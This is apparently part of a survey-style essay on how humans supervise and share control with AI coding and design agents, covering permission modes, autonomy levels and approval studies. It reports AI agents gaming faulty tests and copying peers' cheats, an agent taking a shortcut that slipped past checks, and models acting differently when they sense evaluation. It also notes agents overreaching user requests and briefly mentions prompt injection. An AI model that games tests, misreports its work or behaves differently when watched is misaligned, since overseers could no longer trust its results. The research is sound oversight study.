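The programmer and the agent have a common interface, since both can edit the discount function and run the tests. Anthropic contrasts agents like this one with chat assistants, whose users have to apply the suggestions themselves. Unlike Apple's Maps, which Cimolino and Graham excluded partly because it can only make suggestions, the coding agent can act. The programmer and the agent can also affect each other quickly. Pressing Escape stops the agent immediately, and if a file changes after the agent has read it, Claude Code adds a note about the change to the conversation.

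The argument against calling this session shared control is mostly about timing. The programmer and the agent don't work on the function at the same moment, and the programmer never edits a file. If the programmer goes to lunch, the request to run the tests waits. Abbink and colleagues' stricter definition requires continuous interaction, so it excludes this session, which is closer to supervisory control.

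Cimolino and Graham were more lenient in their survey than in their definition, however. They included the level-design tool Tanagra, although a designer is no more tightly coupled to Tanagra than the programmer is to the agent. The session therefore qualifies as shared control by the standard of their survey, but under their definition it is supervisory control that could become shared control if the programmer started editing too.

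### Editing the same canvas at once

The original definition fits better when people and agents edit the same thing together. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. They built an agent that takes spoken requests and works step by step on the designer's canvas, where each new button or frame appears as the agent creates it.

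Ten professional designers tried a first version. Watching the agent work made them want to join in, by copying a half-finished piece or fixing a detail that was easier to show than to describe. But the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own. It sometimes reversed or misinterpreted them, and the designers this happened to stopped intervening.

After each round of work, the second version, CLEO, compares the canvas with what its own operations should have produced and attributes any difference to the designer. It revises its plan if the designer's edits conflict with it or suggest a new direction. It is also instructed not to undo the designer's changes unless the designer asks.

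Ten designers used CLEO for two tasks each, which produced 214 turns. A turn is one complete run of the agent in response to a request, during which the designer could take several actions.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Left it alone and did something else | 70.1% |
| Watched without stepping in | 68.7% |
| Worked alongside it or used its unfinished work | 31.8% |
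| Gave it further instructions or a new task | 28.5% |
| Stopped it | 8.9% |

Designers chose whichever method seemed easier for each change, adjusting spacing by hand and explaining larger changes aloud. When they didn't know how to correct the agent, they stopped it.

CLEO's Influence is Codependent by Cimolino and Graham's definitions, because the designers responded to its visible work and it responded to their edits. Its Mediation is arguably Selected, since the designer's version is supposed to prevail when the two conflict. None of the 55 surveyed systems has both labels, so CLEO is evidence that the combination is possible.

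The study doesn't show that working at the same time as an agent produces better designs, because Son and colleagues had no comparison group using an agent that made people wait. More than two-thirds of turns contained no simultaneous work, even though the agent was built for it. The results may also not carry over to programming. Son and colleagues point out that agents write text and code far faster than people can read it, and suggest summaries that users could quickly mark "keep", "revise" or "delete".

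### Four labels for the coding session

The agent's role is Delegated, because the programmer hands over work they could do themselves. The label would fit less well if the user were a shopkeeper who couldn't program, just as it fits poorly when a player can't press the button the software presses. Supervision is By Human, because the programmer approves commands and corrects the edit to the test.

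Mediation is probably Selected, because when the programmer presses Escape, the agent's action stops and the programmer's instruction takes precedence, rather than being averaged with the agent's. The label fits the approval requests only loosely, as it does other arrangements in which one actor proposes and the other approves.

Influence is the difficult dimension. Suppose the files stay exactly as they are, but the programmer types "delete the failing tests" instead of "fix the failing tests". The agent will do something quite different, so its actions plainly depend on the programmer's words. But Influence concerns control signals, and the programmer sends the words to the agent, not to the shop's program. Whether a typed instruction counts as a control signal therefore determines the label:

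| What counts as a control signal | Influence | Surveyed systems with the same four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only commands to the files or the terminal | Independent | Three: Tanagra, Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot and another automated driving system |
| The programmer's instructions too | Interpreted | None |
| Instructions, and the programmer's responses to what the agent proposes | Codependent | None |

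Independent is hard to defend for an agent whose purpose is to follow instructions. Interpreted is the most consistent choice, because Cimolino and Graham evidently classify a supervisor's reactions, such as a Tesla driver's, under Supervision. But Codependent is also a reasonable choice, because the programmer reads the agent's exact command before it takes effect and so responds to the agent more directly than the driver responds to the car.

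So the session is either a familiar arrangement or one with no examples in the survey, depending on what "control signal" means. This ambiguity makes the missing combination weak evidence that coding agents are a new kind of partner.

### Who acts and who corrects

The scheme's most useful feature for AI agents is that it separates doing the work from correcting it. Claude Code could take the same six steps in any of several modes, and the AI role would be Delegated in all of them. But who or what checks its work would depend on the mode, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains.

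| Mode | Who checks actions before they happen | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user, for most edits and commands | By Human |
| Accept edits | The user for most commands, but nobody for edits within the project | By Human |
| Auto | A second AI model, for most actions | No category fits |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, with a few exceptions | Unsupervised, unless the user is watching |

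In current versions, new terminal sessions normally start in auto mode, so someone who opened the program and typed the task would probably never see the agent's two requests to run the tests. All four modes could get the same score on a scale of how much work the agent does.

Asking about the two separately also exposes products that hand work to an agent without giving anyone a workable way to correct it. Son and colleagues describe the design agents Figma Make and Lovable as blocking users from intervening while the agent is working. A designer who sees such an agent misunderstand a request has to wait for it to finish before correcting it, so classifying this as By Human would overstate the designer's control.

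Users may also leave an available control unused. Six of the ten designers in Son and colleagues' first study said that experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt, because they feared derailing the work. A product team that recorded By Human would still have to find out whether its users were willing to use the control.

When another program starts Anthropic's Claude Code and nobody is there to answer permission requests, recent versions start in Manual mode by default and deny any action that needs approval, unless the user has arranged for its approval in advance.

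### A session that changes as it runs

When the agent asks to run the tests, the programmer may be able to answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" instead of just yes or no. This answer approves the command and also hands the checking of most later commands to a second model. Supervision then changes partway through the task, while the AI role stays the same.

Users can also change modes by pressing Shift+Tab. In plan mode, the agent studies the files and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit the program until the user approves. Shift+Tab usually leaves this mode, but if a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first. A user who forgot would start the agent editing when they had only meant to change modes. Pilots can make a similar mistake by pressing a button that would be correct in a different mode.

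Labeling each mode separately, as one could for a drone that sometimes flies itself, would deal with most of this. It would work less well for CLEO, whose users moved between watching, editing and giving instructions within a single turn. Some turns included all five kinds of behavior in the table. A timeline of events would describe such a session better than a label.

### Words that are not commands

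The programmer's correction contains a command, "put the test back", and a reason, "it was right". The reason should affect more than one edit, because if the agent later finds another failing test, it has grounds to suspect the program first. A push on a joystick can't convey a reason, and the scheme has no way to record one.

*Symbiotic AI* (Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift from giving computers explicit commands to giving them goals. To send an email, a person used to open a program, write the message, enter an address and press a button. With an agent, the person states the goal and the agent works out the steps. As the agent works out more of the steps, the person's control signal carries less information about what they wanted.

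Even a sentence that gives no command can change what an agent does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

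Vaid told some agents, in one sentence, that the system labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, although they had no examples of cheating to copy. Among agents who didn't get the sentence and saw an empty record of their teammates' work, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence only described how the labels worked, and both groups had the same rule against cheating.

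Instructions can also be lost as a conversation grows, because Claude Code condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that early details may be dropped. The agent might lose the programmer's remark about the test and edit the test again. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a separate file, which Claude Code loads in every session. Without such a file, a user may not notice when an instruction has stopped having an effect.

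The words may not even be the user's, because a web page or file that the agent reads can contain text written to manipulate it. The second model in auto mode is meant partly to block actions that seem to result from such text. If the attack succeeds, the agent's commands depend on someone other than the scheme's two actors.

### Work that the agent hands out

Cimolino and Graham found that in all 55 systems they surveyed, only the human allocates tasks. In the coding session, the programmer chose the task, but the agent chose how to divide it. The agent could also have started a subagent, a second agent with a separate conversation, to find every place where the shop calculates a discount. The subagent would return a summary, and its individual steps would stay out of the main conversation.

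"Delegated" describes the programmer handing work to the agent, but not the agent handing work to a subagent. If the subagent overlooked a file, the main agent would have to catch the omission from a summary, and the programmer would have to catch it from what the main agent did next. "By Human" would still be the natural label, although the programmer would be two steps away from the mistake.

The agent can also give the programmer work. It can ask which of two discount rules applies, and it needs the programmer's approval to run the tests. These jobs are small, but the agent decides what they are and when they arise. A designer could extend the AI role dimension by describing each handover separately, using categories that allow either the human or the agent to hand over the task.

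### More than two actors

Cimolino and Graham limit their scheme to one human and one AI. Influence has four categories because it depends on two yes-or-no questions, whether the AI responds to the human and whether the human responds to the AI. With a third actor, such as a model that reviews the agent's actions, there are six such questions and 64 possible combinations of answers. With four actors there are 12 questions and 4,096 combinations, and a diagram of who responds to whom becomes more practical than a set of named categories.

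Supervision has the same problem: the scheme has no label for software that supervises other software, as happens in auto mode. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically have one advanced agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. AISI tests advanced models before their release, and its tests indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

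One model can also catch another's mistake without stopping the mistake from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared with the reviewer's verdict in a shared record that another agent could read. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, 59, or about a third, cheated too.

The rejected cheats may not explain all 59, since many agents in the other experiment cheated with nothing to copy. But a rejected cheat still contained code that passed the faulty test, which no correct solution could do. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the record would stop the spread.

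Acceptance had a much larger effect than rejection. When agents could see a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid planted some honest agents as well. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30 percent of agents were cheating if these honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent if they posted warnings.

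These agents influenced each other through a record of past work, without needing to see each other's commands in real time. An Influence label based on control signals could therefore miss the connection.

A diagram of who could read whose work would not have predicted the result either, because models responded differently to the same record. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

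The experiments are better evidence that cheating can spread than of how often it does. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task had a test that agents couldn't pass without cheating. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

People also have to supervise groups of agents. Bovo and colleagues ask how many agents one person can supervise at once, and suspect that the answer depends on the task. If ten agents were each repairing a different part of the shop, each pair of programmer and agent could have the label By Human. All ten labels would be correct even if the programmer had time to check only three of the agents.

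### Correction after the effect

In the coding session, the agent had already changed the test when the programmer stopped it. This did no harm, because the agent could put the test back. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and a user can press Escape twice to return to an earlier state. A driver has no comparable way to undo what a car has done. Late correction may be good enough when the work consists only of editing files, and Anthropic recommends accept edits mode for people who would rather review changes afterwards.

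Other actions can't be undone this way. Suppose the shop's tests were badly designed and sent real refunds to customers each time they ran. Restoring the files would not bring the money back. Anthropic says its saved copies can't reverse actions that affect remote systems such as databases. The programmer's last chance to prevent the refunds would be at the request to run the tests, when nothing has gone wrong yet and the command looks routine.

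Timing matters even for a correction sent while the agent is working. If the programmer presses Escape, Claude Code cancels the running command. If the programmer only types "don't send the refunds" and presses Enter, the message waits until the current command finishes. Both are supervision by a human, but the typed message may arrive after the refunds have gone out.

Correcting a mistake late is also less effective once other agents have seen it. In another of Vaid's experiments, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat that the record listed as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced this only to 68 percent. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82 percent if it was already marked as accepted.

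The Supervision dimension would therefore be more useful for agents if it also recorded when the supervisor can intervene (before, during or after the agent's action) and whether the supervisor can reverse the result.

### Agents that respond to being observed

Cimolino and Graham treat supervision as something added to an actor's behavior, with the supervisor correcting the actor's mistakes. This assumes the actor would have behaved the same way without a supervisor. The assumption is safe for a wheelchair's path planner, which has no information about whether anyone is watching, but not for an AI agent, which may be able to tell.

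Models often consider that they might be in an evaluation. AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in the great majority of cases. Considering the possibility does not necessarily change what a model does, so it is more important to know how often it changes the model's behavior.

Anthropic has tried to measure this by having an investigator with access to the model's internal workings review transcripts of its tests. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a significant choice in 43 percent of the transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 36 percent. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

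In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they compared handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they think someone is checking.

Correctly telling a model what the test was for changed its performance substantially in one direction, and an incorrect description changed it in the other. Telling the model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models do badly in tests partly because they guess wrongly what the test is about.

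These findings concern formal tests, not a programmer glancing at a screen, so they don't show that a coding agent edits more carefully while its user is watching. But they do undermine an easy way to test supervision, staging mistakes and counting how many the supervisor catches, because the agent might make different mistakes in ordinary use.

In the functions used earlier for Influence, the agent's command would also have to depend on whether the agent appears to be observed and what it thinks the observer is looking for. A developer could estimate the effect by comparing the agent's errors in staged sessions with its errors in records of real sessions. The two sets of tasks would have to be closely matched, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could look like a response to being watched.

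## Classifications made for AI agents, and how supervision works in use

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the autonomy of AI agents into five levels, each named after the user's role. Several later frameworks have adopted this classification.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

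### Five roles for the user

| Level and role | What the user can do | What the agent does unasked | An open design question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plan the work, call on the agent and approve its suggestions | Offers help, but doesn't act on it | How can the agent tell when a choice depends on the user's preferences? |
| 2. Collaborator | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, change the agent's work and take over at any point | Drafts a plan and gets on with its share | How should the agent respond when the user takes over? |
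| 3. Consultant | Give advice, ask for changes and pause the agent, but perhaps not take over | Plans and does most of the work | When should the agent consult the user? |
| 4. Approver | Set conditions for approval, say yes or no, and supply things like passwords | Does everything except what it is blocked from doing or needs approval for | How can designers prevent meaningless rubber-stamping? |
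| 5. Observer | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch | Does everything, and finds ways around obstacles | What monitoring tools does the user need? |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one request, keeping the model and tools the same. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. As an operator, the user decides to start by looking for reports, and the agent suggests search terms. As a collaborator, the user might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth the trouble.

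When the agent is about to write its report, it might ask a consultant what the report should contain. With an approver, it chooses a format itself, such as a short bulleted document, and asks for a yes or no. It gives an observer the report without asking first.

Agents at both ends of this scale ask for approval, so knowing that a product does so is not enough to determine its level. A Level 1 agent needs the user to call on it or approve its suggestion before it acts, while a Level 4 agent asks for approval only for consequential actions.

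Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would run the agent without a user, then gradually add help until it succeeded often enough. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability. A very capable agent designed for close collaboration might pass with a few approvals and be rated Level 4.

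### How later work uses the levels

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to help classify companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts the levels to agents that analyze satellite images in a crisis, and adds the evidence an agent must produce at each level. Before it can treat its user as a consultant, for instance, an agent must succeed consistently on replays of past events and decline to answer when it should. No agent has formally passed even the first test, and the paper concludes that current evidence supports only Levels 1 and 2.

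Adding evidence is an improvement because the roles describe what a developer intended, and an agent designed to run without supervision isn't necessarily safe to run that way.

Reversibility is harder to fit in. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the levels for regulated industries, treats it as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. The rival scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) includes it in the third of five levels, where people supervise agents and can interrupt them and undo their actions. This is a sensible rule about what to permit, but it can mislead as a description, because people can't undo a sent email however closely they supervise the agent.

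Users may find the roles hard to apply to themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in the pilot of a survey about coding agents. The pilot had only three participants, who found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

On that scale, 203 developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained about 2 percent. A certificate that assigned a coding agent a single level would therefore leave out much of how people use it.

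### Regulating the interface

Feng is also the first author of a study of what agents' users see on the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent products and research systems, among them Claude Code, ChatGPT agent and Figma Make. All were publicly available or documented in detail, worked in several steps and could use tools or take actions. Three of the researchers collected screenshots, grouped the features and arrived at six patterns:

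- The product shows the agent's reasoning, plan and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over from it.
- In "watch mode", the user has to watch while the agent works somewhere sensitive, such as a bank's website, and the agent collects less information there.
- The user can set rules, including when the agent must ask for approval.
- The user can read and edit what the agent remembers about them.
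- The agent works in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, and the product makes this clear.

Products differ in how control passes between the user and the agent. In OpenAI's Operator, the user takes control by hovering over the agent's browser window, and ChatGPT agent has a menu option for this. Cocoa, a research assistant, has a switch beside each step of the plan to assign it to the user or the agent. Interrupting an agent is simpler than taking over, but in both cases the designer has to decide whether the agent should abandon a half-done action, finish it or try to undo it.

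Feng, Kim and colleagues suggest that governments could require such features, as they already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They would start with the features that companies have the least reason to build. For example, many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox is still intact.

An inspector could easily check that a product has a takeover button, but would find it harder to check that the agent stops cleanly or that anyone is paying attention. The researchers acknowledge this problem when discussing watch mode, which they compare to requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. They also warn that the reasoning shown on screen may not match how the model reached its decision. They don't report how many of the 22 systems have each feature, so the study catalogs designs but can't show how common they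 are.

### Two schemes with several dimensions

*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers, mostly about people and AI making creative work together, and divides control into three dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's creative actions, initiative is the ability to contribute without waiting for a prompt, and authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process. The human or the AI can hold each one fully, or they can share it.

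One of their six test cases is Cyborg, an improvised theater show in which an AI writes lines for one of the performers and a human curator chooses which ones the audience will hear. Issak and colleagues classify autonomy as shared because the AI composes the lines. They classify initiative as fully human because the AI writes only in response to the actors, and authority as fully human because the curator makes the final choice. A scale that assigns one overall level would have trouble showing that the AI has considerable freedom in writing lines but no authority over which ones are used.

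The dimensions partly overlap, though. Issak and colleagues define full AI autonomy partly by the absence of human oversight, which seems to belong under authority. None of the six systems has full AI control on any dimension, so the examples don't show how Issak and colleagues would handle this overlap.

The other scheme comes from a survey published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Zou, Huang and colleagues' *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2026). They distinguish four kinds of collaboration:

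- **Delegation:** the person gives instructions at the start and the agent carries them out, as when someone tells it to update an inventory.
- **Supervision:** the person monitors the agent as it works and corrects it.
- **Cooperation:** each does part of a joint task. One might hold a frame while the other guides it into place.
- **Coordination:** they time their actions to avoid getting in each other's way. A cleaning robot might wait until people have left the laboratory.

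Zou and colleagues also classify the person's feedback. It can be a judgment, a correction, guidance or something the agent infers from the person's behavior, and it can come before, during or after the task. Their classification also covers whether the person and the agent take turns or work at the same time, and whether immediate replies are expected.

Delegation and supervision are alternatives here, although the programmer in the earlier coding session did both.

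### One email in five schemes

Suppose a journalist asks a research agent to find five experts on coastal flooding and request interviews. The agent searches, reads papers, chooses the experts and drafts the emails. It shows each draft to the journalist and sends it only if the journalist clicks "yes".

| Scheme | Classification | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cimolino and Graham's four dimensions | Delegated, By Human, Interpreted and, loosely, Selected | The journalist hands over the work and is supposed to catch mistakes | The journalist must catch them before the email goes out |
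| Five user roles | Level 4, approver | The agent needs the journalist only for permission | What the journalist can see when giving it |
| Six interface patterns | Rules for approval, and probably visible actions | Which controls the product has | Whether the journalist uses them |
| MOSAAIC | Shared autonomy, with fully human initiative and authority | The agent chooses the words, and the journalist has the last say | The last say covers the sending, but not the search |
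| ACL survey | Delegation of the research and supervision of the sending, with judgments given during the task | When the journalist responds, and in what form | Whether anyone can undo the result |

The MOSAAIC labels follow those for Cyborg, since the journalist approves drafts much as the curator approves lines. But the agent has also rejected dozens of experts whom the journalist will never hear about, so "fully human authority" overstates the journalist's control.

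A small change to the product can change its labels in some schemes but not in others. If the approval window let the journalist rewrite the draft, the journalist's feedback would count as a correction rather than a judgment in the ACL scheme. In the five roles, being able to edit the agent's work freely is a mark of a collaborator, so the same change might move the agent from Level 4 toward Level 2, even though the agent would do the same work and ask at the same moment. The MOSAAIC labels would stay the same.

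Now suppose the journalist has a deadline and clicks "yes" five times without reading anything. All five classifications stay the same.

### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory to find out what supervising an agent involves in practice. The team there gives routine research tasks to coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and judges whether a scientist would accept how the agents did the work. Passi and Singh describe three ways of overseeing an agent, which differ mainly in timing: steering it beforehand, monitoring it as it runs, and auditing its work afterwards.

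Auditing exposed a mistake behind a result that Ryo, the lead researcher, called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and asked an agent to compare their speeds. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed without the audit.

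Suppose five flies sped up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimeters per second when the light came on. The average is 6, but an agent that looked only at the third fly would also get 6, and it might be badly wrong about the next group. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

That kind of review takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five agents of Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, while working on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards would be quicker, but they warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong.

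In one example of monitoring, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo checked a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had already gone wrong. Checking the graph is much less work than reading everything the agent does.

But the graph can look right when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the lines still alternate and the program runs without an error.

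This case is better evidence about what a monitor should look at than about monitoring itself. The team runs its agents and examines the results and logs later instead of watching continuously, so the fieldwork can't show whether someone would notice a bad graph in time to stop the agent.

The scientists steered the agent through its prompt, and they debated how much to put in it. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' own thinking. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

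An ordinary user wouldn't mind including the solution in the instructions, but writing down every step of the method uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. The user also has to think of each step in advance, and few people would think to tell an agent not to substitute one fly for the rest.

Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a view of its actions, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. These requirements largely match the steps of supervision described earlier. In the products Passi and Singh have observed, builders tend to emphasize the means of intervening, such as a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and the view that an overseer needs to tell when to intervene.

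### How often people approve, interrupt and review

Researchers who study agents probably check them more carefully than most users do. The largest study of ordinary use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions.

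Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It says the increase in interruptions may also have other causes, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks.

The averages are also consistent with another explanation. Suppose 40 percent of experienced users' turns happen under automatic approval. An overall interruption rate of 9 percent could mean that these users interrupt 9 percent of turns whether or not they approve by hand, or that they interrupt 15 percent of the turns they approve by hand and none of the others. Only the first case would support Anthropic's interpretation.

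People interrupt agents for several reasons, not only to correct them. In Anthropic's sample, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32 percent of interruptions. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 percent, the person had enough help to carry on alone.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. For Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. Far more often, after about 46 percent of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The two groups of users may differ, since the developers in *SWE-chat*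 were early adopters working on public projects.

Frequent objections don't guarantee good results. Users objected at roughly the same rate when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. Yet a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code and 0.15 in the jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is a reason not to measure the quality of supervision by the number of objections.

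Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. In their survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they did this for seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, opening files that contain passwords and connecting to outside services. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent, not significantly lower than the 67 percent among everyone else.

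Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The habits were self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

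### An approver who says yes to nearly everything

According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, people approve 93 percent of permission requests. This sounds like rubber-stamping, but it needn't be. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 50 of them are bad:

| | Attentive approver | Approver who refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 48 of 50 | About 4 of 50 |
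| Good requests refused | 22 of 950 | About 66 of 950 |
| Share of all requests approved | 93% | 93% |

The attentive approver is supervising, while the inattentive one has the same approval rate but stops almost no bad requests. If only one in 1,000 of the agent's requests were bad, even a perfect approver would say yes 99.9 percent of the time. Supervision therefore has to be judged by whether the approver refuses the right requests.

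*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing this, in an experiment with a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what its user had asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 113 people supervised a simulated day of the agent's actions by approving each one, relying on an automated reviewer, or writing rules in advance. The rules blocked less of the overreach than either alternative. A human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent made them, despite having a real chance to refuse.

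Sometimes an approval request contains too little information for the user to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative requests to 31. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The reports only cover cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

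A person who would approve anything isn't supervising, even though "approver" correctly describes their role in the design. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for security work, takes this position by setting conditions for the human operator and not counting an operator who can't meet them as oversight. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, add that repeated approval may signal fatigue. A product that treats it as a lasting preference and stops asking could turn a tired user's habit into standing permission.

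### Approving less and interrupting more

Asking for fewer approvals may still be the better design. The software developer Simon Willison considers automated review safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though he notes that it misses some harmful actions. Anthropic argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and benefits if people let it run, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. People have limited attention, and someone who has reviewed 200 harmless requests may have none left for the next one.

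One possible compromise is for a person to approve only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents take. If that is right, the person would have about eight requests to read for every 1,000 actions. The journalist's agent could search and draft freely, and still stop before each email. But it is difficult to recognize which actions are irreversible. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this among their open questions for Level 4, and Anthropic's estimate relies on a model's judgment of which actions can be undone.

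Interrupting can't replace approval for those eight, because an email is sent too quickly to stop. Interrupting also requires a visible sign of trouble, and an agent that uses one fly in place of the group without saying so gives none. Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers interrupted agents that had misunderstood the task, while 34 percent interrupted agents that were about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This suggests that developers don't usually compensate for giving agents more autonomy, although 57 percent of all the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

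Usage records could help distinguish selective supervision from neglect. A selective supervisor is likely to interrupt during sessions in which they approve actions automatically, mostly when the agent is making a mistake. They are also likely to keep manual approval for actions they can't undo, and to interrupt before the agent does damage. Someone who has stopped paying attention might interrupt just as often, but because the agent is slow, or after it has deleted files.

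Researchers could get more convincing evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns experienced users either to approve every action or to watch and interrupt. Both groups would get the same work, containing the same few mistakes, and researchers would compare them on the measure of effectiveness proposed earlier for supervisors and on how many minutes they spent. Some of the mistakes should be irreversible and some should leave a normal-looking result, since users who watch seem most likely to miss those.
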